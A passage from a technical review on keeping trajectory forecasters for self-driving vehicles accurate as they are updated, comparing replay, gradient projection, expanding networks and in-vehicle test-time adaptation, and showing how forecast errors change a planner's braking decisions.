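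Their experiments make it possible to estimate what each part contributes. With a buffer of 40, the average displacement error at the end was:

| Training | ADE (m) |
|---|---|
| New scenes only, no buffer | 3.94 |
| Buffer, reservoir sampling | 2.48 |
| Buffer, storing only unfamiliar examples | 2.25 |
| The same, plus the special pre-training | 2.06 |
| Full retraining | 1.92 |

The first three rows are for a forecaster without pre-training. Adding a buffer gave most of the improvement, and the refinements brought the error to within about 7% of the error from full retraining. A better sampling rule helped less with buffers of 20 and 30 (0.09 and 0.06 metres), and these gains were well within the variation between runs.

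Replay is failing if errors on old data keep rising while the loss on the buffer stays low, because the forecaster is memorizing the stored examples. The developer needs old test cases outside the buffer to detect this.

### Constraining the gradient

Replay only adds the old data's gradient to the new one, so a strong new gradient can still outweigh it. Gradient projection removes the conflict directly. At each step, the software computes the gradient *g* that it wants to follow and the gradient *g*<sub>M</sub> of the average loss on a random batch from the buffer. If their dot product is zero or positive, it follows *g*. If the dot product is negative, it subtracts the part of *g* that would raise the loss on the buffer:

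$$\tilde g = g-\frac{g\cdot g_M}{\lVert g_M\rVert^2}\,g_M$$

In the running example, *g* = (−0.8, 0.6) and *g*<sub>M</sub> = (1, 0), so the projected gradient is (−0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6). To a first approximation, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 now leaves the old loss unchanged but lowers the new loss by 0.036 instead of 0.1, a reduction almost two thirds smaller.

The constraint protects only the average loss over the batch from the buffer. Suppose the batch contains two cases with gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), and its dot product with the new gradient is +0.08, so the software doesn't intervene. The step then lowers the second case's loss by about 0.096 and raises the first case's loss by 0.08. If the first case is the car reversing down a ramp, the forecaster gets worse at it without violating the constraint.

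In their study of gradient conflicts, Lin and colleagues tested projection with a 1,000-slot buffer on eleven INTERACTION locations. They also tested SyReM, a method that combines projection with selective replay. At each step, SyReM draws 16 stored examples at random and replays the eight whose gradients are most similar to those of the latest new data. The idea is that related old examples help the forecaster learn the new location. The first two columns of results average over the stages of training, and the last gives forgetting after all eleven locations:

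| Method | Forgetting, average (points of miss rate) | Miss rate on newest location, average (%) | Forgetting at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 20.32 | 3.89 | 10.10 |
| Projection only | 5.87 | 4.17 | 3.80 |
| SyReM | −0.01 | 2.84 | 1.18 |

Projection alone reduced forgetting but made the forecaster slightly worse at new locations, as the worked example suggests. It also did not reliably reduce forgetting early on. After three locations, forgetting was 19.0 points with projection and 9.6 without it.

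SyReM reduced forgetting to a low level but did not eliminate it. Its average forgetting was −0.01. Two early stages, with values of −4.67 and −3.03, lowered that average because the forecaster was still improving on the first locations. Forgetting was positive in each of the last five stages and reached 3.16 points after the seventh location.

Replacing SyReM's selection with random replay hardly changed forgetting but raised the miss rate on new locations. So the selection helps with learning, while replay of any kind, combined with projection, protects old skills. The selection could be a drawback for rare hazards because it skips stored examples that conflict with the new data, which are the ones where an update is most likely to harm performance. Those examples then depend on projection, which protects only average performance.

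Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older kind of constraint, needs no buffer. It estimates how important each parameter was for the old data and penalises changes to the important ones. EWC forgot less than Kang and colleagues' method did with the smallest buffer they tried (0.42 metres against 0.51), though the difference is within the noise. Its final error was much higher, at 2.88 metres against 2.24. A forecaster that never learned the new scenes well has less to forget, so low forgetting is a good result only if the error on new data is also low.

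### Separate parameters for each kind of traffic

Expanding networks add new parameters for each kind of traffic, or domain, and freeze the old ones. Training on a new domain therefore can't overwrite the parameters for an earlier one, such as roundabouts. The developer doesn't need old recordings, but the vehicle has to decide which parameters to use for the scene in front of it.

*DECODE* (Li, Zhu and Liu, 2024) adds a specialised final layer for each new domain to a general forecaster, which is pre-trained on diverse traffic and then frozen. To save space, a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates each layer's parameters from a short code for the domain, so the layers need not be stored separately. When the hypernetwork learns a new domain, training penalises changes to the parameters it generates for the old codes.

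On the road, another component estimates how closely the scene resembles each specialist's training data. The system picks the specialist with the closest match and blends its output with the general forecaster's, giving the general forecaster more weight when the match is weaker.

The researchers trained on roundabouts, then motorways, then urban intersections, with a separate German dataset for each. These are the final errors (minADE, in metres) in each domain, with the mean of the three:

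| Method | Roundabouts | Motorways | Intersections | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General forecaster, no update | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.49 | 23.51 | 0.76 | 8.92 |
| EWC | 1.82 | 6.43 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| DER++ (replay) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| DECODE | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Plain fine-tuning was far worse than no update at all, and EWC could not handle such large changes between domains. DECODE forgot very little, with error rising by an average of 0.044 metres after it learned a domain. But DER++, a simple replay method that trains on both recorded paths and earlier outputs, finished with about the same mean error. DECODE's endpoint error was slightly lower (1.53 metres against 1.65). Its main advantage over replay is therefore that it doesn't need the old recordings.

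If a scene looks familiar but the specialist's forecast is wrong, the blend will favour the wrong forecast. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that blending makes DECODE always at least as good as the general forecaster. They also report that the familiarity score distinguishes the domains almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.988, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. But motorways and roundabouts are easy to tell apart, and intersections in two neighbouring cities would be a harder test.

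Adding a specialist can change the forecast for an old case even when existing parameters are frozen, because a different specialist may now handle the scene. After DECODE learned intersections, its average error rose from 0.53 to 0.58 metres on roundabouts and from 0.52 to 0.60 metres on motorways. These averages don't show whether a few cases became much worse or many became slightly worse. Work on DEITP, another expanding forecaster, found forgetting in individual cases. A developer who adds a specialist should log which specialist handles each old test case before and after the update, and inspect the cases where it changed.

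A frozen forecaster can also get worse if the perception software that feeds it changes. Schischka and colleagues trained their camera-based model on cars, then froze the forecasting part and kept training the rest. The model lost more of its performance on cars than a version whose forecasting part kept training too, because the detector's internal features had shifted.

### Adding a new kind of road user

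New data sometimes include a new class of agent, such as e-scooters. In a system that forecasts from camera images, the developer may label the e-scooters in the new recordings but not the cars and pedestrians around them. Training then treats every unlabelled car as background, and the model learns to ignore cars.

The method that Schischka and colleagues developed for this, OMEN, uses the old model as a labeller. It works in four steps:

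1. The old model detects the old classes in the new recordings. Because the recordings continue, OMEN can use its detections in later frames as the path that each agent took, which is more accurate than using the old model's forecast.
2. A general image model outlines the objects it recognises. OMEN gives no weight in training to new detections that don't match an outline of the right class.
3. OMEN selects 30 old sequences for replay, with a preference for scenes with many agents in motion.
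4. The model trains on the human labels for the new class, the automatic labels for the old classes, and the replayed sequences.

On nuScenes, the team added seven classes one at a time, starting with cars and pedestrians and ending with buses. They scored the model out of 100 for finding agents and forecasting their paths. Without protection against forgetting, the final model scored 1.8 overall and zero for cars. OMEN scored 15.6, and full retraining with all labels scored 19.9.

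OMEN came close to full retraining for cars (30.0 against 32.8) but scored much lower for pedestrians (15.8 against 25.7). OMEN trained on at most 300 sequences per class, so the pedestrian gap may come from weak learning as much as from forgetting. Even so, good results for cars would not justify releasing a version with such a gap. On Argoverse 2, with more data and a shorter forecast of three seconds, OMEN's overall score was much closer to full retraining's (29.4 against 30.8).

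Unlike the replay and projection studies above, this one also tested planning. In the open-loop test, the model planned a path for its own vehicle, and the researchers compared it with the human driver's path. After training on cars only, the two paths were 0.80 metres apart on average, and 0.25% of planned paths led to a collision. After training on all seven classes, the figures were 0.66 metres and 0.16%, close to the 0.66 metres and 0.14% from full retraining. However, adding trailers as the fourth class raised the collision rate from 0.18% to 0.21%, so a developer releasing each version in turn would have had reason to stop there.

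The team ran the closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images as the vehicle moves. In each of its 14 scenarios, the vehicle must avoid a stationary, oncoming or crossing obstacle. OMEN scored about the same as full retraining and had a slightly lower collision rate. However, a collision-avoidance step adjusted the planned paths in both systems and may have hidden differences between them. The comparison also doesn't include a count of pass-to-fail cases.

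OMEN relies on old classes still appearing in the new recordings. If an operator collects data on a motorway, the old model will find no pedestrians there to label, and only the 30 replayed sequences can keep the new model from forgetting them. The researchers did not test this situation. They also point out that OMEN treats any class it has not learned as background, so it will ignore a new kind of road user until it is trained on it.

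### How well the results would transfer to a fleet

Most of the evidence for replay and projection comes from Dual-LS, H2C and SyReM, which overlapping teams developed and tested on INTERACTION with the same underlying forecaster. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups with different data would be. The DECODE experiments strengthen the case for replay, because another team found that simple replay also worked well on three other datasets.

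The experiments also present each location as one block. Fleet data rarely arrives this way, because a fleet that expands to a new city usually keeps driving in the old ones, so its new logs also contain familiar scenes. This should make forgetting milder than in the experiments. However, a gradual change in driving habits might go unnoticed for longer than a sudden switch between locations.

In the Dual-LS paper, Li and colleagues defend the division by saying that clear boundaries make comparisons fair. They add that the method never receives the boundaries, so it could run on a mixed stream. That is a good reply to the objection that the method depends on artificial blocks, but it doesn't show how well the method would work without them. The experiment by Kang and colleagues is closer to a real stream because its neighbouring scenes often resemble each other, but each stage had only 50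 training examples and 20 test examples.

Comparisons with full retraining are sometimes unfair to it. H2C had lower errors than full retraining in three of the four sequences, but Lin and colleagues allowed each method only one pass through the data so that they could compare the methods on equal terms. A developer preparing a release can make many passes, and full retraining would then probably have lower errors than H2C. The SyReM paper argues that long offline training is scarcely viable for systems with strict real-time requirements. That may be true of a model that learns inside the vehicle, but not of one that a developer trains in a data centre over several days.

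Storage is the other argument for small buffers. H2C kept only 0.8% of the examples, and it warns that a growing archive could exceed a vehicle's storage capacity and that privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping everything. The privacy concern applies to any operator, but the storage argument is weaker for a forecaster that learns from tracks and maps, which take up far less space than camera recordings. An operator that can store 20% of its tracks has no reason to copy a 1,000-slot buffer from a benchmark.

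The choice of metric also limits the conclusions. The replay and projection studies measure displacement and misses, but don't report whether the predicted path probabilities became worse. The INTERACTION studies define the miss rate as the share of all six predicted endpoints that fall outside a small box around the true one. If a car could merge in front or behind, a forecaster that covers both possibilities gets a worse score than one that puts all six endpoints on the outcome that happened. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from less varied forecasts, which might be worse for planning.

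Lin and colleagues leave the effect of H2C on planning to future work. Schischka and colleagues measured planning, and *ContinualDrive* applies replay and projection to planners themselves. But no evidence yet shows that less forgetting leads to safer driving for Dual-LS, H2C or SyReM.

### Which method suits which constraint

The evidence is strong enough to rule out plain fine-tuning whenever the new data differ much from the old. It is too weak to rank the better methods by a few centimetres of error. A developer can therefore choose mainly by what is available:

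| Situation | Method to try first | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Old recordings available, enough time to train on all of them | Full retraining | Small cities and rare hazards |
| Old recordings available, but updates must be quick | Replay with a large buffer and reserved slots for known hazards | Old test cases that are not in the buffer |
| Room for only a small sample of old data | Replay with both sampling rules, plus projection if forgetting remains high | Slow learning on the new data, and single cases that get worse |
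| Old recordings no longer available | An expanding network such as DECODE | Old cases that move to another specialist |
| A new class of agent, with no budget to relabel old classes | Automatic labels plus a small buffer, as in OMEN | Each old class separately, especially pedestrians |

The methods in the first two rows are the natural starting point for most operators that train a forecaster on tracks in a data centre. An operator can also combine them by running quick replay updates between occasional full retrainings. Each full retraining would start from scratch, so it would remove damage that had built up over the quick updates. None of these studies tested such a schedule, so the developer would have to test how many quick updates the forecaster can take before it begins to fail on old cases.

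## Adapting the forecaster inside the vehicle

Retraining and replay take place in a data centre after the fleet has recorded the new traffic, whereas test-time adaptation changes the forecaster's parameters during the drive. Forecasting suits test-time adaptation better than most tasks because the paths that the tracker records serve as labels without human annotation. If the perception software labels a pushchair as a bicycle, the drive provides no correct label to replace it.

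### The loop and its delay

The vehicle repeats five steps for the agents it tracks:

1. It forecasts an agent's path and stores the forecast with its inputs.
2. It waits while the tracker records where the agent goes.
3. It compares the recorded path with the stored forecast.
4. It changes some of the parameters to reduce the error.
5. It makes the next forecast with the new parameters.

The wait sets the pace. The vehicle can fully score a six-second forecast only six seconds later, as this timeline for the car on the ramp shows:

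| Time | What the vehicle has observed | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car nearing the end of the ramp | Make and store a six-second forecast |
| 1 s | One second of the car's path | Score the first second of the forecast |
| 3 s | Three seconds of the path | Score the first half |
| 6 s | The whole path | Score the whole forecast and update |
| 12 s | The six seconds after the update | Fully score the first forecast made with the new parameters |

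At 25 metres per second, the vehicle travels 150 metres in the six seconds it takes to collect the full label, so the label usually arrives too late to help with the car being forecast. It can only improve later forecasts, and the vehicle needs another six seconds to measure whether they improved.

The vehicle can also update the forecaster earlier, using the part of a car's path it has seen so far. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction*, tested this with three-second forecasts at an intersection and a roundabout. Updating on the last 0.3 seconds of a car's path reduced the error over the next 0.3 seconds by 20.5% at the intersection and about 28% at the roundabout, but barely changed the error over three seconds. When they compared which layers to adapt, waiting more than 0.7 seconds to update made forecasts worse. They attribute this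 to the driver's behaviour having changed by then.

*T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for forecasters moved between datasets. With a similar updating method and three-second forecasts, waiting for the full path gave an average error of 0.69 metres, compared with 0.91 metres for waiting half as long. The results probably differ because the two studies adapted to different things. A driver who is braking now may accelerate a second later, but the road layouts and customs of a new city stay the same for the whole drive, so an older label is still useful.

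### Updating only the last layer

A forecaster has millions of parameters, but a few seconds of driving provide very little data. Many designs therefore change only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into positions. Wang and colleagues estimate the parameters with a variant of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating unknown quantities from noisy measurements.

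Suppose the forecaster predicts that a car will travel *φw* metres in the next tenth of a second, where the feature *φ* is 2 and the parameter *w* is currently 1. The filter also keeps a variance *S* for its uncertainty about *w*, say 0.01, and a variance *σ*² for measurement noise, say 0.04. When it observes the distance *y*, it computes

$$K=\frac{S\varphi}{\varphi^2S+\sigma^2},\qquad w'=w+K\,(y-\varphi w)$$

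With these numbers, *K* is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. If the car travels 1.8 metres instead of 2, *w* falls to 0.95 and the next forecast is 1.9 metres. With four times as much measurement noise, *K* would be 0.1 and *w* would fall only to 0.98.

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, build such a filter into the forecaster before deployment. During offline training, they run the filter's updates and train the rest of the network to produce features that make those updates work well. On the road, each agent gets its own last layer. The filter uses only the error in the first predicted step, so it can update at every new observation instead of waiting for the full horizon to pass.

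The researchers trained one version on pedestrians in Cyprus and tested it outside a hotel in Zurich. It reduced its error by more than 90% in the time ordinary fine-tuning took to reduce it by 40%. They also moved a forecaster from nuScenes to Lyft's driving data from Palo Alto. In one example, its forecasts overshot at first, improved after half a second of observation and clustered tightly around the true path after one second. The researchers attribute the overshoot to the difference in frame rate between nuScenes (two frames a second) and the Lyft data (ten). An operator adapting to a new city with its own sensors would not have this easy error to correct.

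How well this design works also depends on how accurate the modified forecaster is before it adapts. When Park and colleagues added this kind of layer to their network, adaptation greatly reduced the error. But the modified network was so inaccurate beforehand that its final error on six-second forecasts was still higher than that of the original network without adaptation (1.31 metres against 0.97).

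### Updating the whole network with T4P

T4P changes all layers. To do this safely with few examples, it adds a self-supervised task, which needs no human labels. The network has to reconstruct hidden lanes and hidden parts of agents' tracks from what remains visible. This trains it to represent how agents relate to each other and to the road more directly than comparing forecast and actual positions does.

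T4P also stores 128 numbers for each agent under its tracker ID, and adjusts them to how that agent moves. At the end of a scene, T4P averages these numbers within each class of agent, and new agents in the next scene start from their class's average.

The table shows the error (minADE over six paths, in metres) without adaptation, with a filter on the last layer, and with T4P:

| Trained on → tested on | Forecast | No adaptation | Filter | T4P |
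|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 s | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 s | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The gains are largest for forecasters trained on INTERACTION, whose drone recordings cover only a few junctions and merges. A forecaster trained on Waymo's data improved by 12% to 14%, which is probably a better guide to how much a commercial forecaster would improve. All these errors were measured on the new dataset, so they don't show whether the forecaster got worse on the data it was first trained on.

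The second task, reconstruction, matters most for updating the input layers. In the move from nuScenes to Lyft, training on position errors alone gave an error of 0.84 metres with the input layers unchanged and 0.94 metres with them updated. With reconstruction added, updating all layers gave the lowest error, 0.78 metres.

Data arriving at ten frames a second leave 100 milliseconds to process each frame. T4P kept up even when it updated at every opportunity. The filter processed only 3.3 frames a second, or about 300 milliseconds per frame. Park and colleagues measured these speeds on a workstation graphics card, which would not have been running the vehicle's other software at the same time.

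### Learning from pedestrians in batches

A slower design collects several minutes of tracks before each update. *Improving Pedestrian Prediction Models with Self-Supervised Continual Learning* (Knoedler, Salmi and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2022) presents one for mobile robots that share space with pedestrians. The robot records the people around it for 200 seconds, uses their later positions as labels, and then makes 250 training passes over the new examples. It adds 100 stored examples for replay and applies elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important parameters.

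In simulation, Knoedler and colleagues trained the forecaster in three environments, one after another, and repeated this with four different orders. Plain training raised the average error in earlier environments by 0.10 to 0.20 metres, while the full method, which combines replay with the penalty, raised it by 0.01 to 0.04 metres. With replay alone, the increase was 0.03 to 0.05 metres, which was not significantly different from the full method in the one order they tested for statistical significance. The penalty alone was much less effective, with an increase of 0.05 to 0.12 metres.

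The method also beat plain training in tests with real pedestrians whose positions came from an accurate motion-capture system. With the robot's own sensors, the evidence consists of examples in which the forecaster learned how people walk around corners. Robots in halls also have an easier task than cars, because people walk slowly and a robot can usually stop. Still, updating in batches has a safety advantage, because the parameters stay fixed between updates and the robot could test each new version on stored cases before using it.

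### P2-TTA and end-to-end driving models

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, present P2-TTA, which adapts end-to-end networks. It learns from the vehicle's own motion rather than the paths of other agents. One part of its loss measures the distance between the vehicle's current position and where the previous frame's plan would have put it. The other part measures the uncertainty of the perception outputs. Reducing that uncertainty makes detections more confident, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee they are correct.

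P2-TTA changes only the scale and offset parameters of selected normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The reported average is 0.11% of all parameters, but the reported parameter counts give a tenth of that. In UniAD, one of the driving models, P2-TTA changes 30,208 of about 132 million parameters. On a data-centre processor, an update takes 19.9 milliseconds on average and 47.2 milliseconds in UniAD.

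P2-TTA applies two safeguards to each update. It first clips every changed parameter to within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values. It then recomputes the previous frame's plan with the new parameters, and restores the old ones if the predicted position is no closer to the observed one than before. P2-TTA also returns to the original parameters at the start of every nuScenes scene. In NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the execution of a planned path, it makes a single update and resets after each sample.

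The main experiments added heavy noise to the camera images. On nuScenes, noise raised UniAD's path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25. The collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.95% with noise and fell to 0.72% with adaptation. Across six models, P2-TTA recovered on average 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collisions. The average for path accuracy is raised by one model that recovered 94.8% of a loss of only about 2 centimetres. The other five averaged 24.7%.

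On NAVSIM, noise lowered most of the seven models' scores by at least 9 points on a 100-point scale. The models regained between 0.2 and 0.8 points, which was on average 9.3% of what they had lost.

The team also ran a test without artificial noise, which is closer to what an operator faces when expanding to a new city. They trained a model called SparseDrive on Boston data and ran it in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation reduced its path error from 1.32 to 1.25 metres in the first district, from 1.06 to 0.90 in the second and from 1.08 to 0.98 in the third. Its error in Boston was 0.61 metres, so most of the added error from the move remained.

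The nuScenes and NAVSIM tests do not show that P2-TTA is safe on the road. The nuScenes test compares plans with a recording, and in NAVSIM the surrounding traffic does not respond to the vehicle. The recordings also give P2-TTA a better training signal than it would have in service. A human drove the recorded car, so matching its position moves the plan towards human driving. When the model drives, the vehicle goes roughly where the plan sent it, so even a bad plan will tend to match the vehicle's position.

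Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test in the simulator Bench2Drive, with five models on ten routes each. On clean images, 18 of the 50 runs had a collision. On noisy images, 33 did without adaptation and 28 with it. The driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, improved for all five models. But where they tried several configurations of P2-TTA, they reported the one with the best score, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

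### Wrong labels

The labels used to adapt the forecaster come from the tracker, so tracking errors can make them wrong. Suppose the tracker in the filter example swaps two cars' identities, and the car appears to move 5 metres in a tenth of a second. The error is 3 metres, so *w* rises from 1 to 1.75. The forecaster then predicts that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will travel at 35. In T4P, a swap would also give each car the numbers that T4P had learned for the other.

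Limiting how much each update can change the parameters contains this kind of damage. If the software let *w* change by no more than 0.05 per update, the next forecast would be 2.1 metres instead of 3.5. In the noise experiment with UniAD, removing P2-TTA's limit cut the recovery in path accuracy from 29.5% to 15.2%. This result supports limits in general, but the experiment didn't include tracking errors.

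Checking each update helps less because the check uses the same label as the update. Fang and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding motion blur and errors in the vehicle's measured position and heading. With typical errors of 1 metre and 2 degrees, UniAD recovered 57.5% of its lost path accuracy. With errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees, it recovered none, although collisions still fell. The software should therefore reject physically impossible tracks before they become labels.

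### Overfitting and slow drift

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a few seconds of updates can overfit the forecaster to one junction. In *AOL*, an early study of pedestrian forecasting from video, Huynh and Alaghband (2020) found that one adapted network did worse at the start of a video than the same network without adaptation. Ivanovic and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on pedestrian data overfitted the forecaster and made its probabilities less reliable.

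Resetting to the deployed model removes whatever the vehicle has learned, good or bad. In UniAD, P2-TTA recovered nothing in the first five frames of a scene, about 17% in the next five, and 27% after thirty. At two frames a second, the vehicle would get no benefit from adaptation for the first 2.5 seconds after each reset. Real roads have no scene boundaries, so an operator would have to choose when to reset, perhaps after each junction or after a fixed time. Fang and colleagues did not compare reset intervals, so their results are of little use for choosing one.

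Without resets, small errors can add up, and P2-TTA's limit would not stop them. The limit is centred on a moving average that takes 20% of its value from each new version. If every update pushes a parameter to the edge in the same direction, the average moves by 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 per frame. After *N* frames the parameter can be this far from its original value:

$$0.005+0.001\,(N-1)$$

In the worst case, that is 0.044 for a 20-second scene with 40 frames and about 7.2 after an hour, which is very large for scale parameters that usually start near 1. The model therefore stays close to the tested one mainly because of the resets. A second limit, centred on the deployed parameters, would keep it close even if a reset came late.

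Some evidence also supports rollback, which undoes an update that fails a check. Without it, UniAD's recovery in collisions fell from 34.8% to −1.5%, slightly worse than no adaptation. However, removing all the safeguards at once left a recovery of 21.2%, and in another model, ST-P3, it made almost no difference to collisions. The check covers one position of one vehicle, so an update can pass it and still worsen the forecast for a cyclist. Some scenarios got worse after adaptation even with every safeguard in place.

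Adapting only when traffic is unfamiliar would reduce exposure to all of these problems. On clean images, P2-TTA reduced path error by only 1.9%, so there is little to gain in familiar conditions. *Forecasting the Past* offers a possible trigger. An added network takes the first half of a track that the vehicle has already observed and predicts the second half, and the gradient of its error indicates how unfamiliar the situation is. The vehicle does not have to wait for a label, and the forecaster stays unchanged. Fang and colleagues and Knoedler and colleagues both leave for future work the question of when to adapt.

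### A fleet of different models

If one vehicle spends the morning on motorway ramps and another spends it near schools, they will have different parameters by noon. They may give different forecasts for the same cyclist, and neither will be running the version that engineers tested. After a crash, engineers would need the exact parameters in use at the time to reproduce the forecast. Storing them is practical if few parameters change. The 30,208 that change in UniAD, for example, take up about 120 kilobytes at standard precision.

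Adapting a shadow copy of the model in the background avoids the problem. The deployed model keeps supplying forecasts to the planner, while the copy's forecasts go only to a log. Each time a label arrives, the vehicle scores both forecasts. Engineers can then see where the adapted copies did better or worse, and use those cases in an ordinary update that they test before release.

Running a shadow copy takes extra computing and doesn't improve the vehicle's driving in the unfamiliar city that day. The log also can't show how the planner would have acted on the adapted forecasts. None of these studies tested a shadow copy or a fleet, so the argument for a shadow copy is based on reasoning rather than measurement. It is still the sensible default for a road vehicle, whether or not the rules allow learning after approval, because the measured gains from adaptation are modest for forecasters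 trained on large datasets, and no study has yet shown that adaptation makes driving on real roads safer.

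## How a worse forecast becomes a worse plan

A forecasting error matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. The vehicle may follow the same path despite an error of several metres, but a much smaller error can make it brake too late. The effect depends on where the error occurs and how the planner uses the forecast, which displacement error does not measure.

### Costs and collision constraints

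Many planners solve an optimisation problem afresh every fraction of a second. They look for the controls *u* (acceleration and steering) and the resulting states *z* (position, speed and heading) with the lowest total cost over the next few seconds. In simplified form:

$$\min_{u,z}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}J(z_k,u_k)+J_N(z_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k),\quad \lVert p(z_k)-\hat s_k\rVert\ge r$$

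Here *J* is the cost of one time step, *J*<sub>N</sub> is the cost of the final state, and *f* is a model of how the vehicle moves. The last condition is the collision constraint, which requires the vehicle's position *p*(*z*<sub>k</sub>) to stay at least *r* metres from *ŝ*<sub>k</sub>, the forecast position of the other agent.

*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) builds on a planner of this kind. The planner's cost function rewards progress along the route and penalises abrupt controls, straying from the route and getting close to another agent's forecast position. An update that shifts a forecast by half a metre within the next lane may therefore just make the vehicle keep a little more to one side. But if the new forecast crosses into the vehicle's own lane, the constraint can rule out the current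 plan, and the vehicle has to brake or swerve.

Some planners also use the forecaster's uncertainty estimate. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability of coming within *r* metres of the other agent. Suppose the limit is 1% and the forecast position has a standard deviation of 1 metre along the lane. The planner then adds a margin of about 2.3 metres to *r*. If an update makes the forecaster overconfident, so that its estimated standard deviation falls to 0.5 metres while its displacement error stays the same, the margin halves and the real probability of getting too close rises to about 12%.

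### A missed cut-in and a false one

Suppose the self-driving vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second. A car 18 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 15 metres per second behind a slow lorry, starts to move into the vehicle's lane. The vehicle is closing on the car at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². If it brakes at once, the gap shrinks by 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres before their speeds match, leaving 8 metres.

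If the forecaster recognises the cut-in one second late, the vehicle has already used up 10 metres and has only 8 left for braking. It hits the car at a closing speed of

$$\sqrt{10^2-2\times5\times8}=\sqrt{20}\approx4.5\ \text{m/s}$$

| Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m left |
| 0.5 s | 3 m left |
| 0.8 s | The gap just closes |
| 1.0 s | Impact at 4.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | Impact at 8.4 m/s |

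An update that lengthens the delay from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds reduces the final gap from 7 metres to 4. Adding the same 0.3 seconds to a delay of 0.6 seconds turns a near miss into a collision.

Now suppose the car stays in its lane but the forecaster predicts a cut-in. The vehicle needlessly brakes hard for two seconds, slowing from 25 to 15 metres per second. A driver behind who brakes equally hard, but 1.5 seconds later, loses 10 × 1.5 = 15 metres of following distance. A driver who started 20 metres behind ends up 5 metres behind, but one who started 12 metres behind hits the vehicle.

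Displacement error is the same for a missed cut-in and a false one, because in both cases it measures the distance between the "stays" path and the "cuts in" path. If the car takes two seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways, both mistakes have an ADE of about 2.9 metres over six seconds and an FDE of 3.5 metres. An update could therefore replace missed cut-ins with false ones, or the reverse, without changing the average score.

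Errors in timing barely affect ADE or FDE. A forecast that contains the cut-in but starts it one second late has an ADE of only about 0.6 metres and an FDE of zero, but the vehicle still hits the car if the forecast makes the planner brake one second late.

### Planning for one path or several

Suppose the forecaster gives "stays in lane" a probability of 0.7 and "cuts in" 0.3. A planner that uses only the most likely path holds its speed. It relies on frequent replanning to correct a wrong choice, which works here only if the forecast changes within 0.8 seconds. A planner that must find a single plan safe for both paths brakes to 15 metres per second, although the other car will probably stay in its lane.

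A contingency planner prepares a separate plan for each possibility but makes all the plans start in the same way. Mustafa and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\tau}\ J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b})+\sum_{\lambda}p(\lambda)\,J_{\text{cont}}(\tau_{t_b:T},\lambda)$$

where *τ* is the plan, *λ* is one of the other driver's possible intentions, *p*(*λ*) is its forecast probability, and *t*<sub>b</sub> is the branching time, when the plans separate. The shared start is necessary because, as *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) explains, the controller cannot know at the beginning which possibility will occur.

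With a branching time of one second, the vehicle in the example can't hold its speed during the shared part, because it would hit the car if the car cut in. But it doesn't have to brake hard. If it brakes at about 1.7 m/s² for one second, the gap shrinks by 9.1 metres and the closing speed falls to 8.3 metres per second. If the car cuts in, the gap shrinks by another 6.9 metres under full braking, which leaves 2 metres. If the car stays in its lane, the vehicle has lost only 1.7 metres per second of speed.

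This works only if the vehicle can tell by the branching time which predicted path is correct. Mustafa and colleagues warn that a wrong branching time can put the vehicle on the wrong branch and cause a collision, and that forecast probabilities are often poor. Their planner therefore keeps updating the probabilities as it observes the scene. Suppose the other car drifts sideways, and such a drift is four times as likely before a cut-in as otherwise. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.3 to (4 × 0.3) / (4 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.63.

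More branches need more computation. Dropping unlikely paths would reduce it, but Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues consider that a safety risk because a road user may still take one of them. For each forecast path, their planner works out a corridor of positions that the self-driving vehicle could safely occupy. When two corridors overlap enough, it merges them and keeps only the area that is safe for both paths. The smaller set of plans still covers every path in the forecast.

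An update can therefore harm the two kinds of planner in different ways. Lowering the probability of a cut-in from 0.3 to 0.05 doesn't affect the likeliest-path planner, which was already ignoring the cut-in. The contingency planner gives that branch's cost less weight and so accepts harsher braking there, but the collision constraint still applies. If the update removes the cut-in from the forecast, neither planner has any protection against it. Adding implausible paths also harms planning. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) notes that contingency planning can become too cautious in complex traffic.

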